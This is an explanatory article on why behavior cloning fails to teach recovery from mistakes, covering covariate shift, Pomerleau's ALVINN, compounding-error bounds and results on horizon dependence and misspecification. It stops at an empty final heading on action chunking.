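# Why imitating careful experts does not teach recovery from mistakes

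## What does copying an expert leave out?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing rules for it, as with driving a car or folding a shirt. The simplest version trains the system to do what the expert did in each recorded situation. A system trained this way can closely match the expert's recorded actions and still fail when it acts alone, because it eventually makes a mistake and a good expert's recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. Researchers have known of this weakness since the 1980s.

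### One car on one road

Suppose a car with a camera behind its windscreen is driving on a single-lane road. Its state at each moment consists of its distance from the centre of the road, the direction it points and the way the road bends ahead. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Here the action is a steering angle. The human driver has a policy too, and although nobody can write it out, engineers can record a demonstration, which lists the states the car passed through on one drive and the steering angle the driver chose in each.

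Behavior cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in those recorded states. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the usual recipe. Cut the drives into loose pairs, each made of a state s and the expert's action a, and ignore the order they came in. Choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the policy's answer moves away from the expert's. For a steering angle this is commonly the squared difference between the two angles. For a choice among a few fixed actions it is −ln π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. Then adjust the policy until the average over all M pairs is as small as possible:

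L = (1/M) Σ ℓ(a, π(s))

The weak point is the averaging. A policy's state distribution is how often that policy visits each state when it is the one acting, and the M pairs all come from drives in which the human was acting. Two different quantities are therefore in play:

- training loss = average of ℓ over states drawn from the expert's distribution
- loss in use = average of ℓ over states drawn from the learner's distribution

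Behavior cloning trains a car to match the expert in states the expert visited, but whether the car stays on the road depends on its errors in the states it reaches when it drives itself. As Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) write in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, behavior cloning "only teaches an agent what the expert did at states the expert visited".

Suppose the record has 6,000 frames, and the car is more than half a metre from the centre in six of them. Two learned policies both steer exactly as the driver did within half a metre of the centre. Farther out, policy A steers back towards the middle and policy B holds the wheel straight. They differ on only one frame in a thousand, and if the driver had never strayed that far, their training losses would be identical. If a gust pushes the car 60 centimetres to the right and turns it slightly towards the verge, policy A brings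 it back, but policy B keeps its course until the car leaves the road.

Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs seen in training and those met in use. A change of weather can cause it, but in imitation learning the learner's own actions do, so nobody can sample the new distribution until there is a learner to drive the car. According to Santana, the drift can start because the network is too small to reproduce the expert's decisions, there are too few demonstrations, the sensors are noisy or the controls are delayed. Once the car is somewhere unfamiliar, further errors become more likely and can compound at a rate that depends on the task.

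Off-policy data comes from situations that someone else reached, such as the frames from the human's drives, while on-policy data comes from situations that the learner reached itself. *PARTNR* (2022) gives the example of a robot that sorts blocks into bowls. The expert never put a block in the wrong bowl, so the offline demonstrations never showed a misplaced block. The half-trained robot did misplace blocks, and a teacher who was present could then show it what to do next.

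### Why a held-out test misses the gap

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold out part of the data, train on the rest and score the result on the held-out part. This detects a policy that has merely memorised its training frames, but it cannot detect the problem with policy B, because the held-out frames come from the same driver and contain off-centre positions just as rarely.

Driving researchers call this kind of scoring open-loop evaluation. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's own steering determines what the camera records next. According to *CriticalScenes* (2026), open-loop scores cannot capture how a planner's actions and the scene around it affect each other. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats a low loss on held-out data as necessary but not sufficient evidence of driving ability.

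The gap shows up in current systems. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark of 28 kinds of critical traffic event on which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, against 81% for a planner built from hand-written rules. Better open-loop scores did not reliably bring better closed-loop ones. Those events are harder than everyday driving, and the 19-point difference could have several causes besides missing examples of recovery. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a finding by a team at Waymo, the driverless-car company, that closed-loop failures fell along a regular curve as open-loop loss fell within one family of network designs. The relationship did not hold across different designs. An engineer can therefore learn something from held-out loss when scaling up one design, but choosing between designs requires closed-loop tests.

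### ALVINN and the driver who drove too well

Dean Pomerleau ran into the problem at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, while building a small neural network to steer a modified Chevy van. The system was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), and its first version had no human teacher. *ALVINN*, his 1988 paper, describes training it on 1,200 computer-drawn road images that placed the van at many positions and angles. The correct answer for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the road centre seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

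That training set contained plenty of recoveries because a program that places the van all over the road can draw off-centre views as easily as centred ones. Pomerleau expected images from a person's driving to contain too few. Near the end of the paper, he warned that training on such images must also include examples of returning to the road centre after a mistake.

Pomerleau switched from computer-drawn images to a human teacher because the images took about six hours of computing to make, and busier roads would have needed a far more elaborate program. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) calls the new method training "on-the-fly". A person drives, and the network learns to match the person's current steering direction from the camera image. He expected two problems. Because the driver keeps to the middle of the road, the network never encounters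 a situation it must recover from during training. A long straight stretch also fills the training set with near-identical images, which can erase what the network had learned about bends.

In a later chapter in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau explains why he dropped the obvious remedy of having the driver swerve on purpose. Someone would have had to turn learning off whenever the driver steered away from the centre and back on for the return, or the network would have learned to swerve off the road as well. The driver would also have had to swerve in many different settings, including in traffic.

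He made the missing examples in software. He knew the camera's position and angle relative to the ground, so a program that assumed flat ground could calculate what the camera would have seen from slightly to the left or right. Each real frame gave 14 such copies. In the 1991 version, they were shifted in quarter-metre steps, seven to each side. Later he used random shifts of up to 0.6 metres and rotations of up to six degrees.

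The driver's steering direction was wrong for these shifted views, so each one needed a new label. Pomerleau took the point on the road that the driver was steering towards, two or three seconds of travel ahead, and computed the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. With l as the distance ahead and d as the distance by which the van would miss the point if it drove straight, the radius of the arc is

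r = (l² + d²) / 2d

On a straight road, a van that is half a metre off course and aims at a point ten metres ahead steers back along a gentle curve with a radius of about 100 metres. With such examples included in the training data, about five minutes of human driving at four miles per hour was enough to train the 1991 network.

Shifting the viewpoint to make the copies exposes ground at the edge of the picture that the camera never recorded. The first method of filling in this ground smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear correlated so closely with the correct steering that the network came to rely on it, and it drove poorly on real images, which had no smears. A better method, which extended the lines along the direction of the road, cut the steering error on 100 test images by 37%.

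Pomerleau also tested three networks on 100 metres of bicycle path. The first, trained only on raw camera images, soon ran off the right-hand side. The second, trained with shifted images added, stayed on the path but averaged 29 centimetres right of centre. The third, trained with shifted images and a buffer of older images for variety, averaged under three centimetres from the centre. The training stretch had ended in a long right turn, and Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on overlearning that turn. Because the shifted images helped with both difficulties he had foreseen, the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning to recover.

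The method also depended on knowledge that the driver did not supply. Pomerleau had one formula for how the road would look from any position and another for how to steer back to the centre. Nobody has equivalent formulas for a robot folding a shirt.

### The more careful the expert, the thinner the record

A record of an expert's work contains each situation in proportion to how often the expert gets into it, and much of an expert's skill lies in avoiding bad situations. This creates a selection effect, because the same skill that makes the expert worth copying keeps bad situations out of the data, starting with near-misses.

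Pomerleau's measurements allow a rough estimate of how few examples of recovery a careful driver provides. With a human at the wheel on the bicycle path, the van averaged 4 centimetres right of centre, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 centimetres. If such offsets followed a bell curve, a position half a metre from centre would be more than eight standard deviations from the average and would practically never occur. Pomerleau also quotes a study of highway drivers that found standard deviations of up to 16.6 centimetres. For a driver whose position varied that much, half a metre is three standard deviations, which would occur in roughly one frame in 400 and give about 250 examples of recovery per 100,000 frames. Real driving probably has more extreme moments than a bell curve allows, so the estimate for the careful driver is surely too low, but that driver would still provide very few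 examples.

In robotics, the people who assemble the data often make examples of recovery even rarer. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) discarded demonstrations with slow grasps or grasping mistakes, which left very few examples of recovery. The last training stage of *π0.5* (2025), a model that controls household robots, used only successful episodes below a length limit. Such a limit tends to remove fumbles followed by a second try, because they take longer than clean successes. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found recovery behaviour in 3.68% of episodes in the robot dataset DROID.

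Developers use careful demonstrations because a model trained on sloppy ones learns to work sloppily. According to *π0* (2024), a model trained only on high-quality data does not learn to recover from mistakes, and one trained only on low-quality data does not learn to act efficiently. The developers therefore trained π0 first on a broad mixture of data and then on a curated set. The training data for *π0.7* (2026) deliberately includes failed episodes, each labeled for quality.

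*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test, using real robot arms trained on four tabletop tasks. With 50 successful demonstrations per task, the robots succeeded in 37.5% of trials from a normal start. When something had already gone wrong at the start, such as a misplaced object, they succeeded in none of 80 trials. Adding 300 successful demonstrations by human hands raised success from normal starts to 45%, but success from failed starts stayed at zero. Adding 50 robot demonstrations of recovery instead raised success from failed starts to 52.5%.

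That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of recovery data, because human hand movements transfer poorly to a gripper. In a fairer comparison, where training included 300 human demonstrations of recovery but no robot recoveries, the robots succeeded from only 8.8% of failed starts. The test failures also resembled those in the recovery training, which favors recovery data. Even so, 350 examples of doing the task correctly gave the robots no measurable ability to recover from failure.

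Conversely, demonstrators who make mistakes can teach a robot to recover from them. In *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016), people who were far from expert dropped objects, bumped into shelves and tried again while demonstrating simple tasks. The researchers kept everything, including the failed attempts. The trained robot corrected its own mistakes, and the researchers judged that it would rarely have finished a task without doing so.

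### Recovery, reasons and information

A cloned policy can fail for reasons other than a lack of recovery examples. When the recorded driving never includes the car half a metre off-centre, the learner does lack those examples, and adding frames from off-centre positions, labelled with the correct steering, will supply them.

The learner may instead copy the expert's actions without learning the reasons for them. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction. Going the other way, it swerved from side to side, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The human had been following the road, but in the training images, following the ditch would have produced the same steering. More images from the same direction would not have helped, because the network needed images in which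 following the road and following the ditch required different steering.

The learner may also lack information the expert had. For example, a driver might turn off at a junction because a passenger told them to, but a camera that records no sound would miss the instruction. The same image could then be paired with turning off in one recording and driving straight on in another, and the learner couldn't work out which was right from images alone, however many it had.

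These gaps are hard to tell apart in practice because any of them can make a car drive off the road even when its model scored well on held-out data. But they need different fixes, so fixing one may not help with another.

This also applies to language models, as well as to cars and robots. A language model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It is first trained on human writing by minimising the same −ln π(a|s), with the writer as the expert. Jain and colleagues call this training behavior cloning.

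## How fast do small errors grow?

Suppose a cloned policy disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand. Whether that is good enough depends on how long the task is and what happens after a mistake.

Imagine a robot that has learned to walk along a narrow ledge by copying an expert. At each step on the ledge it has the same small probability ε of stepping wrongly. One wrong step lands it on the ground below, and every step it takes down there also counts as wrong. The horizon, T, is the number of steps in the task. Step t goes right only if the robot has made no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability (1−ε)^t. Adding up the chances of being wrong gives

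expected wrong steps = Σ [1 − (1−ε)^t], summed from t = 1 to T

While εT is well below one, this sum is about εT²/2. Now take a robot with the same error rate that follows a line painted on a flat floor and gets back onto the line after each error. It can expect εT wrong steps. With ε = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Steps in the task (T) | Wrong steps, painted line | Wrong steps, ledge |
|---|---|---|
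| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 |

Increasing the task length from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps the robot takes on the ledge. The growth slows on longer tasks only because the robot can't take more than T wrong steps in a task of T steps. This growth of total error with task length is called compounding error, and it happens because one error makes later errors more likely.

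### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how bad this can get. Let each step of a task cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the total cost that a policy π can expect over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. A held-out test estimates exactly this number. Writing π* for the expert, the theorem is

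J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The argument is short if the expert always acts the same way in a given state. Start the learner and the expert in the same place and give them the same luck, so that any gust of wind hits both. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, the two have taken the same actions and are in the same state. Let ε_t be the rate of disagreement at step t on the expert's states. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is then at most ε_t. After that, the error rate on the expert's states gives no information about what the learner will do, so the proof charges it the maximum of 1 for each of the T−t+1 steps that remain, counting the current one:

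J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ ε_t (T−t+1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε

The last step holds because the T values of ε_t average to ε. One factor of T counts the steps where the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps that one mistake can ruin. If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle expression equals εT(T+1)/2, so the ledge robot reaches about half the bound.

If a task becomes ten times longer, the error rate ε must be a hundred times smaller to keep the bound on extra cost the same. Once the number of steps T reaches 1/ε, the bound equals T. Even a policy that fails at every step has an extra cost of at most T, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

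Kääriäinen had found quadratic growth in 2006, in a problem of predicting sequences. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the formula for the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 − [1 − (1−2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

Suppose a sequence is built from two symbols, and an error flips every later output until another error flips it back. With ε = 0.001, this gives on average 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. Chance cancellations therefore help on long sequences but make little difference on short ones.

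The theorem measures ε on the states the expert visits. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) mistakenly restates it with ε as the error rate on the learner's own states. With that definition, the expected number of disagreements in T steps would be Tε by definition, and there would be no compounding to explain.

The quadratic growth also depends on penalizing the learner at every step. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks that either succeed or fail, where the bound is proportional to Tε. If the expert never fails, the learner can fail only if it makes a mistake, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the ε_t. At ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner would therefore fail at most 10% of the time. For the same numbers, the quadratic bound is ten lost steps out of a hundred, also 10%.

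### What one mistake costs

The ledge and the painted line differ in recoverability, which is how little one wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. Ross and colleagues measure this by comparing two ways to finish the task from a state the learner reaches. In one, the learner takes any single action and the expert does the rest. In the other, the expert acts from that state on. The largest amount by which the first can exceed the second in total cost is u, so a low u means high recoverability. On the painted line u is 1, because the expert steps straight back. On the ledge u can be as large as T, because even the expert cannot climb up again.

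If ε′ is the learner's error rate on its own states, the extra cost is at most uTε′. The proof switches control from the learner to the expert one step at a time, starting with the last step. Each of these T switches changes the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert at that step. DAgger, a training method in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, gets its linear bound by lowering ε′ directly.

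In many tasks u does not grow with T. If the effect of a mistake fades by a tenth at every step once the expert is in control, u is on the order of ten, however long the task is. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, similarly suggests reading the T in the quadratic bound as the length of time one mistake can keep doing harm. If somebody lifted the ledge robot back up 50 steps after each fall, the expected number of wrong steps in 10,000 would be fewer than 500, compared with 9,001 in the table.

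High recoverability does not by itself prevent a clone from failing, though, because it measures what the expert could repair, and the clone must have learned how to make those repairs. On the single-lane road, a human driver could easily steer the car back to the centre, so u is small. Policy B still leaves the road because its ε′ is large, even though its ε is tiny.

Spencer and colleagues connect the two error rates by assuming that the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Then ε′ is at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most the smaller of uTCε and T²ε. With u = 1, C = 50, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 50 wrong steps instead of 1,000. But C must be very large if the learner often reaches a state that the expert rarely visits, and no finite C works if the expert never visits that state.

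### Three states that reach the bound

*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) works through a three-state example showing that the T²ε bound is nearly tight without further assumptions. The expert starts in state s₀, moves to s₁ and stays there, collecting a reward of 1 at each of the remaining T−1 steps. The clone behaves perfectly in s₁, but in s₀ it takes the wrong action with probability Tε. That action leads to s₂, where the clone stays and collects nothing.

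The expert spends only one step of the T in s₀, so the clone's average error on the expert's states is Tε/T, or ε. Its expected loss is the chance of going wrong at the start times everything it then misses:

Tε × (T−1) = εT(T−1)

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the clone makes a mistake at the start in one run out of ten and loses 9.9 of the 99 rewards on average. That is about twice the loss on the ledge at the same error rate, because all the errors happen at the start, when the most reward can still be lost.

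The clone can lose just as much even when it is possible to escape s₂. Suppose one action in s₂ leads back to s₁, and the expert would take it. Then u is only 1, but the expert never enters s₂, so the demonstrations don't show which action leads back.

Ross and Bagnell gave their own example of quadratic loss. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that the example assumes a learner that errs at rate ε, whereas actual behavior cloning would lose nothing on that task after a single demonstration. The same is true of the three-state example, since one recording contains the right action for both s₀ and s₁. So a clone with error rate ε can lose this much, but a clone trained on plenty of data won't necessarily have that error rate. Later work has also found conditions under which the bound doesn't depend on the horizon at all.

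### When actions are continuous

The quadratic theorem counts an action as wrong unless it is identical to the expert's. That makes sense for chess moves or words, but it also makes a steering angle that is off by a thousandth of a degree an error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner with n recorded examples can get within about 1/n of the right action but matches it exactly with probability zero. In that case ε is 1, so the bound gives no useful limit on the learner's error.

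Sorting the angles into a fixed number of bins makes exact agreement possible again, but it adds a rounding error. The lower bound in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) multiplies this error by the horizon, and more data does not remove it. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the error can even grow exponentially.

With continuous actions, a more natural measure of error is the learner's distance from the expert's path. Suppose this distance is multiplied by a factor g at each step. If g is 0.9, a fresh error of one millimetre at every step never adds up to more than a centimetre. If g is 1.05, a single error of one millimetre grows to 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) gives a general upper limit of this kind, in which the distance at time t is at most the policy's error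 along the expert's path times (L/β)(e^(βt) − 1), where L and β are constants. This does not establish whether any learner must come close to that limit.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved that on some systems learners cannot avoid exponential error growth, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and keeps the system stable. Stability here is a strong condition. If the expert controls two copies of the system that start in different states, the gap between them shrinks by a fixed factor at every step, up to a constant, and the effect of any past disturbance fades at the same rate. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe this condition as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

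The lower bound comes in two versions. In both, ε_n is an error that some algorithm can reach on the expert's states, up to a constant factor, after n demonstrations.

| | Stable version | Unstable version |
|---|---|---|
| System without control | Settles down | May run away |
| System under the expert | Settles down | Settles down |
| Learners that the bound covers | Those that return "simple" policies | All that learn only from the demonstrations |
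| Dimensions of the state | A fixed number | At least 8 ln(2T) |
| Error in use, up to a constant | At least the smaller of 1.05^T × ε_n and 1/(ML²) | At least the smaller of 2^T × ε_n and 1 |

A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and its randomness has the same shape in every state. L and M limit how sharply its average action can change and bend as the state changes. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* notes that ordinary behavior cloning with a squared loss produces such policies, at least if the network is smooth. The bound does not depend on how the learner arrived at its policy, so the stable version also applies to reinforcement learning from recorded data, even when the learner knows the cost function.

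Suppose ε_n is one millionth. If we ignore constants and caps, an error that grows as 1.05^T reaches 1 after about 283 steps, and one that grows as 2^T reaches 1 after about 20. Halving ε_n through better training delays this by only about 14 steps in the stable version and one step in the unstable version. Under the quadratic bound, by contrast, cutting the error rate to a quarter allows the task to be twice as long without raising the bound.

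### How demonstrations can hide the answer

It seems odd that errors should explode in a system that settles down both by itself and under the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues explain it with a pair of systems that look the same in the expert's demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, x and y. For one choice of constants, the next state without any control is

- system 1: x becomes 1.2x + 0.3y, and y becomes −0.3x + 0.6y
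- system 2: x becomes −0.95x + 0.3y, and y becomes 0.6y

A controller can add a value to each coordinate at every step. In the demonstrations, the expert adds −0.3y to the first coordinate, which keeps x at zero while y shrinks by 40% a step. This happens in both systems, so the recordings are identical.

The learner has to copy the −0.3y. It must also respond if x is not zero, say by adding a·x to the first coordinate. Since −0.3y cancels the 0.3y, x no longer depends on y and is multiplied at each step by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.2 and −0.2 in system 1 and between −0.05 and 1.95 in system 2. No number lies in both ranges, and the best compromise, a = −0.125, makes x grow by 7.5% a step in either system. The expert knows which system it is in and uses a = −1.2 in system 1 and a = 0.95 in system 2, but it never needs that response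 in a demonstration.

Something still has to push the learner off x = 0. In the full construction, half of the runs start in a separate region where the right action is a complicated function of the state, which the learner can only approximate from n demonstrations. From there, the expert moves exactly to x = 0, but the learner misses by about ε_n.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a system of this kind. As training went on, behavior cloning's validation loss fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random control inputs did badly at first but beat every learned policy over a whole run, because the system damps disturbances unless the controller reacts to them wrongly. A diffusion policy, which can spread its probability over several different actions, did better than plain cloning. It improved further when it carried out four or eight actions at a time without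 observing the state in between, which is called action chunking. Until it observes the state again, the policy cannot respond to its own drift with the wrong correction.

Action chunking works here because the system settles down if left alone. In the unstable version, waiting makes errors worse. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 2 or −2, and the learner does not know which. A policy can still cope if there is only one coordinate, for instance by remembering which way x last moved, but no strategy works once there are enough coordinates. For a task of 1,000 steps, the theorem requires about 61.

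Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the unstable version rules out any purely algorithmic fix that keeps the same distribution of demonstrations. An imitation algorithm turns demonstrations into a policy, whatever network or loss function it uses. When different systems produce demonstrations that look alike, the algorithm receives the same information in each case, and any policy it returns will fail on at least one of those systems. The theorem covers policies that have memory, respond abruptly or use any kind of randomness. More recordings of the same kind lower ε_n but do not stop the doubling. The learner needs other information, such as practice on the system itself or demonstrations that stray from the usual path. Knowing the system's dynamics would also be enough in principle, because the learner could then reject any policy that makes the system unstable.

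### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Like the three-state example, these results are about worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that for any algorithm of the given kind, a specially built family contains some system on which it fails. They did not show that a particular robot arm or car is such a system. Many robot arms are probably no worse than the stable version. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy for an arm often outputs only a desired position, and a fast low-level controller then moves the arm there. That controller keeps the combined system stable even when the policy isn't receiving new observations, and under this condition action chunking provably prevents exponential growth.

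The demonstrations may also be better than those in the construction, where x never leaves zero. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behavior cloning with a smooth policy is enough if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in every direction. The error in use is then at most the error on the expert's states, plus a small term for the edges of the distribution, times a factor that grows in proportion to T. This holds even for systems that are unstable without control, provided the expert stabilises them. The guarantee applies only if the training error is below a threshold that depends on how sharply the density of the expert's states changes. For a bell curve, the threshold falls as the curve narrows, so a learner has to copy a very precise expert more accurately than a less precise one.

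## When does plain copying hold up?

The bounds so far take the learner's error rate ε as given and show how much harm it can do. In practice, ε depends on the number of demonstrations, so anyone collecting data needs to know how many a task requires and whether a task twice as long requires more. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, the longer task does not require more demonstrations.

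The most important condition is that the expert is realizable, meaning the learner's model class contains a policy identical to the expert's. Otherwise the model is misspecified, as when a network has too few parameters or has to steer from a blurrier picture than the driver had. The theorem also requires that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and some number R, that the learner uses the same policy at every step, and that training minimises the logarithmic loss −ln π(a|s), summed over each demonstration.

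Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from, and |Π| their number. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, then after n demonstrations the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times

R × log|Π| / n

The horizon T does not appear in the bound. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the full formula limits the shortfall to 1.4% of R with 95% confidence, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000. Neural networks have infinitely many possible settings, so their bounds need other measures of complexity in place of log|Π|.

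### Counting whole runs instead of steps

The older analysis gives a worse answer because it combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. Suppose each run has 100 steps, and a learner disagrees with the expert somewhere in 1% of runs. If it gets every step wrong in those runs, its error rate per step is 1%. If it makes only one mistake in each, the rate is 0.01%. An analyst who knows only that the rate per step is at most 1% has to allow for one mistake in every run, which adds the extra factor of T (here 100) by putting all the runs at risk instead of 1% of them.

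Foster and colleagues work with ρ, the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run. A run without a disagreement earns what the expert would have earned, and any other run loses at most R, so the expected shortfall is at most Rρ. ρ is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting because, as in the proof of the quadratic bound, the two runs match until the first disagreement, so either both contain one or neither does. The expert's recordings therefore measure ρ for the learner's own runs too, with no covariate shift to correct for. Each demonstration counts as one example, however long it is, and n demonstrations bring ρ down to about log|Π|/n.

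This is consistent with the example of the robot on the ledge. In that example, ε stayed at one in a thousand as the task grew, so the chance of a mistake somewhere in a run rose from about 10% at 100 steps to 63% at 1,000. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations fixed. The bound on ρ then does not change as the task grows, and a learner that makes at most one mistake per run must have a lower ε on a longer task.

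The guarantee takes four forms, depending on how the reward accumulates and whether the steps share a policy. Here Π₁ is the largest set of candidates at any single step.

| Bound on the shortfall, up to a constant | One policy for all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most R, whatever the horizon | R log\|Π\| / n | T R log\|Π₁\| / n |
| Reward of up to 1 at every step | T log\|Π\| / n | T² log\|Π₁\| / n |

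In the lower left cell, T appears only because a longer run has more reward to lose. The right-hand column has another factor of T because the learner must learn T separate policies, so the lower right cell again grows quadratically. Practical systems almost always use one network for all steps, so they belong in the left-hand column.

No method can improve on the lower left cell in general. Foster and colleagues built a task with two states and two actions in which even a learner that can question the expert falls short by about T/n, although each mistake sets the learner back only one step. Questioning the expert can still help enormously on particular tasks, as in another of their examples, where the expert's first move is very hard to copy but any mistake in it is easy to correct at the next step.

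The choice of loss matters less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. A deterministic learner that matches every recorded action gets the same rate when the loss just counts mismatches. The two losses differ when training stops short of the optimum. An excess error of ε in the mismatch count can then reduce total reward by RTε, whereas an excess of ε in the logarithmic loss reduces it by about Rε. But much of that difference is a change of units, because the mismatch count is an average over steps and the logarithmic loss is a sum over the whole demonstration. In practice, the logarithmic loss is easier to optimise and also works for experts who act at random. For those experts, though, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T² when every step carries a reward.

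### The same task for longer, or a harder task

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. Each expert was a trained network, and its learner had the same architecture but started from random weights, so the learner was capable of representing the expert's policy exactly. The researchers also rescaled rewards so that the most a learner could lose was the same for short and long runs. In Walker2d, the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert hardly changed as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, it fell slightly between 50 and 300 steps, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more frames to learn from.

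Two other tasks gave a different result. In one, a car on a grid dodges obstacles on its way to a goal. In the other, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, closes a string of brackets in the right order. As the horizon rose from 10 to 40 steps, the shortfall rose slightly for the car and clearly for the brackets. The theory permits this, because longer bracket strings need a more complicated policy and so a larger Π. The researchers used the size of the expert network's weights as a rough measure of complexity, and it grew much more with the horizon for the brackets than for the car. The evidence for this explanation is weak because it comes from only two tasks and an indirect measure.

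A walker that takes 500 steps mostly repeats what it did in the first 50. Cooking a three-course meal not only takes longer than boiling an egg but also requires more skills, so the theorem does not guarantee that the meal can be learned from as few demonstrations.

### Experts the learner cannot match

Spencer and colleagues assume unlimited demonstrations, so the only errors left are those that more data cannot remove. They sort problems into three regimes.

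In the easy regime, the expert is realizable and enough data drives ε to zero. Spencer and colleagues found that the usual simulated benchmarks fall in this regime. With 25 expert runs, plain cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with the expert's 5,496, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, compared with 4,487. Its worst result was on the four-legged Ant, where it scored 3,353 compared with 4,186 and scores varied widely. They criticize the benchmarks as too easy to reveal compounding error. The criticism also applies to the walker experiment by Foster and colleagues, which shows that the theory describes the easy regime correctly but doesn't show how many real tasks fall in it.

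In the hard regime, the model is misspecified and the expert never visits some of the states the learner reaches. Some error remains however many demonstrations there are, and the learner's performance gap with the expert can grow as T²ε unless the learner can query the expert again.

Between them is what Spencer and colleagues call the Goldilocks regime. The model is still misspecified, but the expert occasionally visits every situation the learner will, so C, the cap on how much more often the learner visits any state, is finite. With u again as the cost of one mistake, the extra cost is at most

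min(TCuε, T²ε)

so coverage helps whenever Cu is smaller than T. The highway driver whose position varied by 16.6 centimetres would be half a metre off-centre in about one frame in 400. If a clone spent a tenth of its time out there, C would be at least 40. Taking C as 40 and u as 1, the bound for a drive of 10,000 frames is 250 times lower than the quadratic one. The steadier driver on the bicycle path was practically never that far out, which makes C so large that only the quadratic bound is left.

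When C is finite, engineers can use a simulator to remove it from the bound without collecting new demonstrations. They run the learner in the simulator, estimate how much more often it visits each recorded state than the expert did, and weight that example proportionally more in training. A model too small to copy everything then fits most closely in the situations it will encounter. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks are in this middle regime, but they did not measure how many.

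Foster and colleagues also considered misspecification, where even the best available policy disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε₀ per step. The bound for a learner that counts mismatches then becomes RT(log|Π|/n + ε₀), which they say is tight in general. More demonstrations shrink only the first term. If ε₀ is 0.001 and there are 1,000 steps, the second term is as large as the entire reward.

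Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found horizon dependence in an experiment of this kind. Their experts controlled a simulated walker, dog or humanoid and could read its exact state. The learners received only the last three camera images, which do not always reveal that state. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps, scaled the rewards to the same range and divided each shortfall by the learner's average error in predicting actions. If errors had not compounded, this ratio should have stayed flat as the horizon grew. It rose strongly for behavior cloning and less for DAgger.

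Song and colleagues contrast this with the flat curves that Foster and colleagues found, and suggest that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of horizon dependence than too few demonstrations. That fits the theory, but the two papers differ in other ways too. Song and colleagues used other simulated bodies and trained with squared error. The loss probably doesn't explain the difference, since Foster and colleagues got similar results with squared and logarithmic loss on Walker2d. A cleaner test would give the same learners the exact state and check whether the dependence on the horizon disappears.

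### Committing to several actions at once

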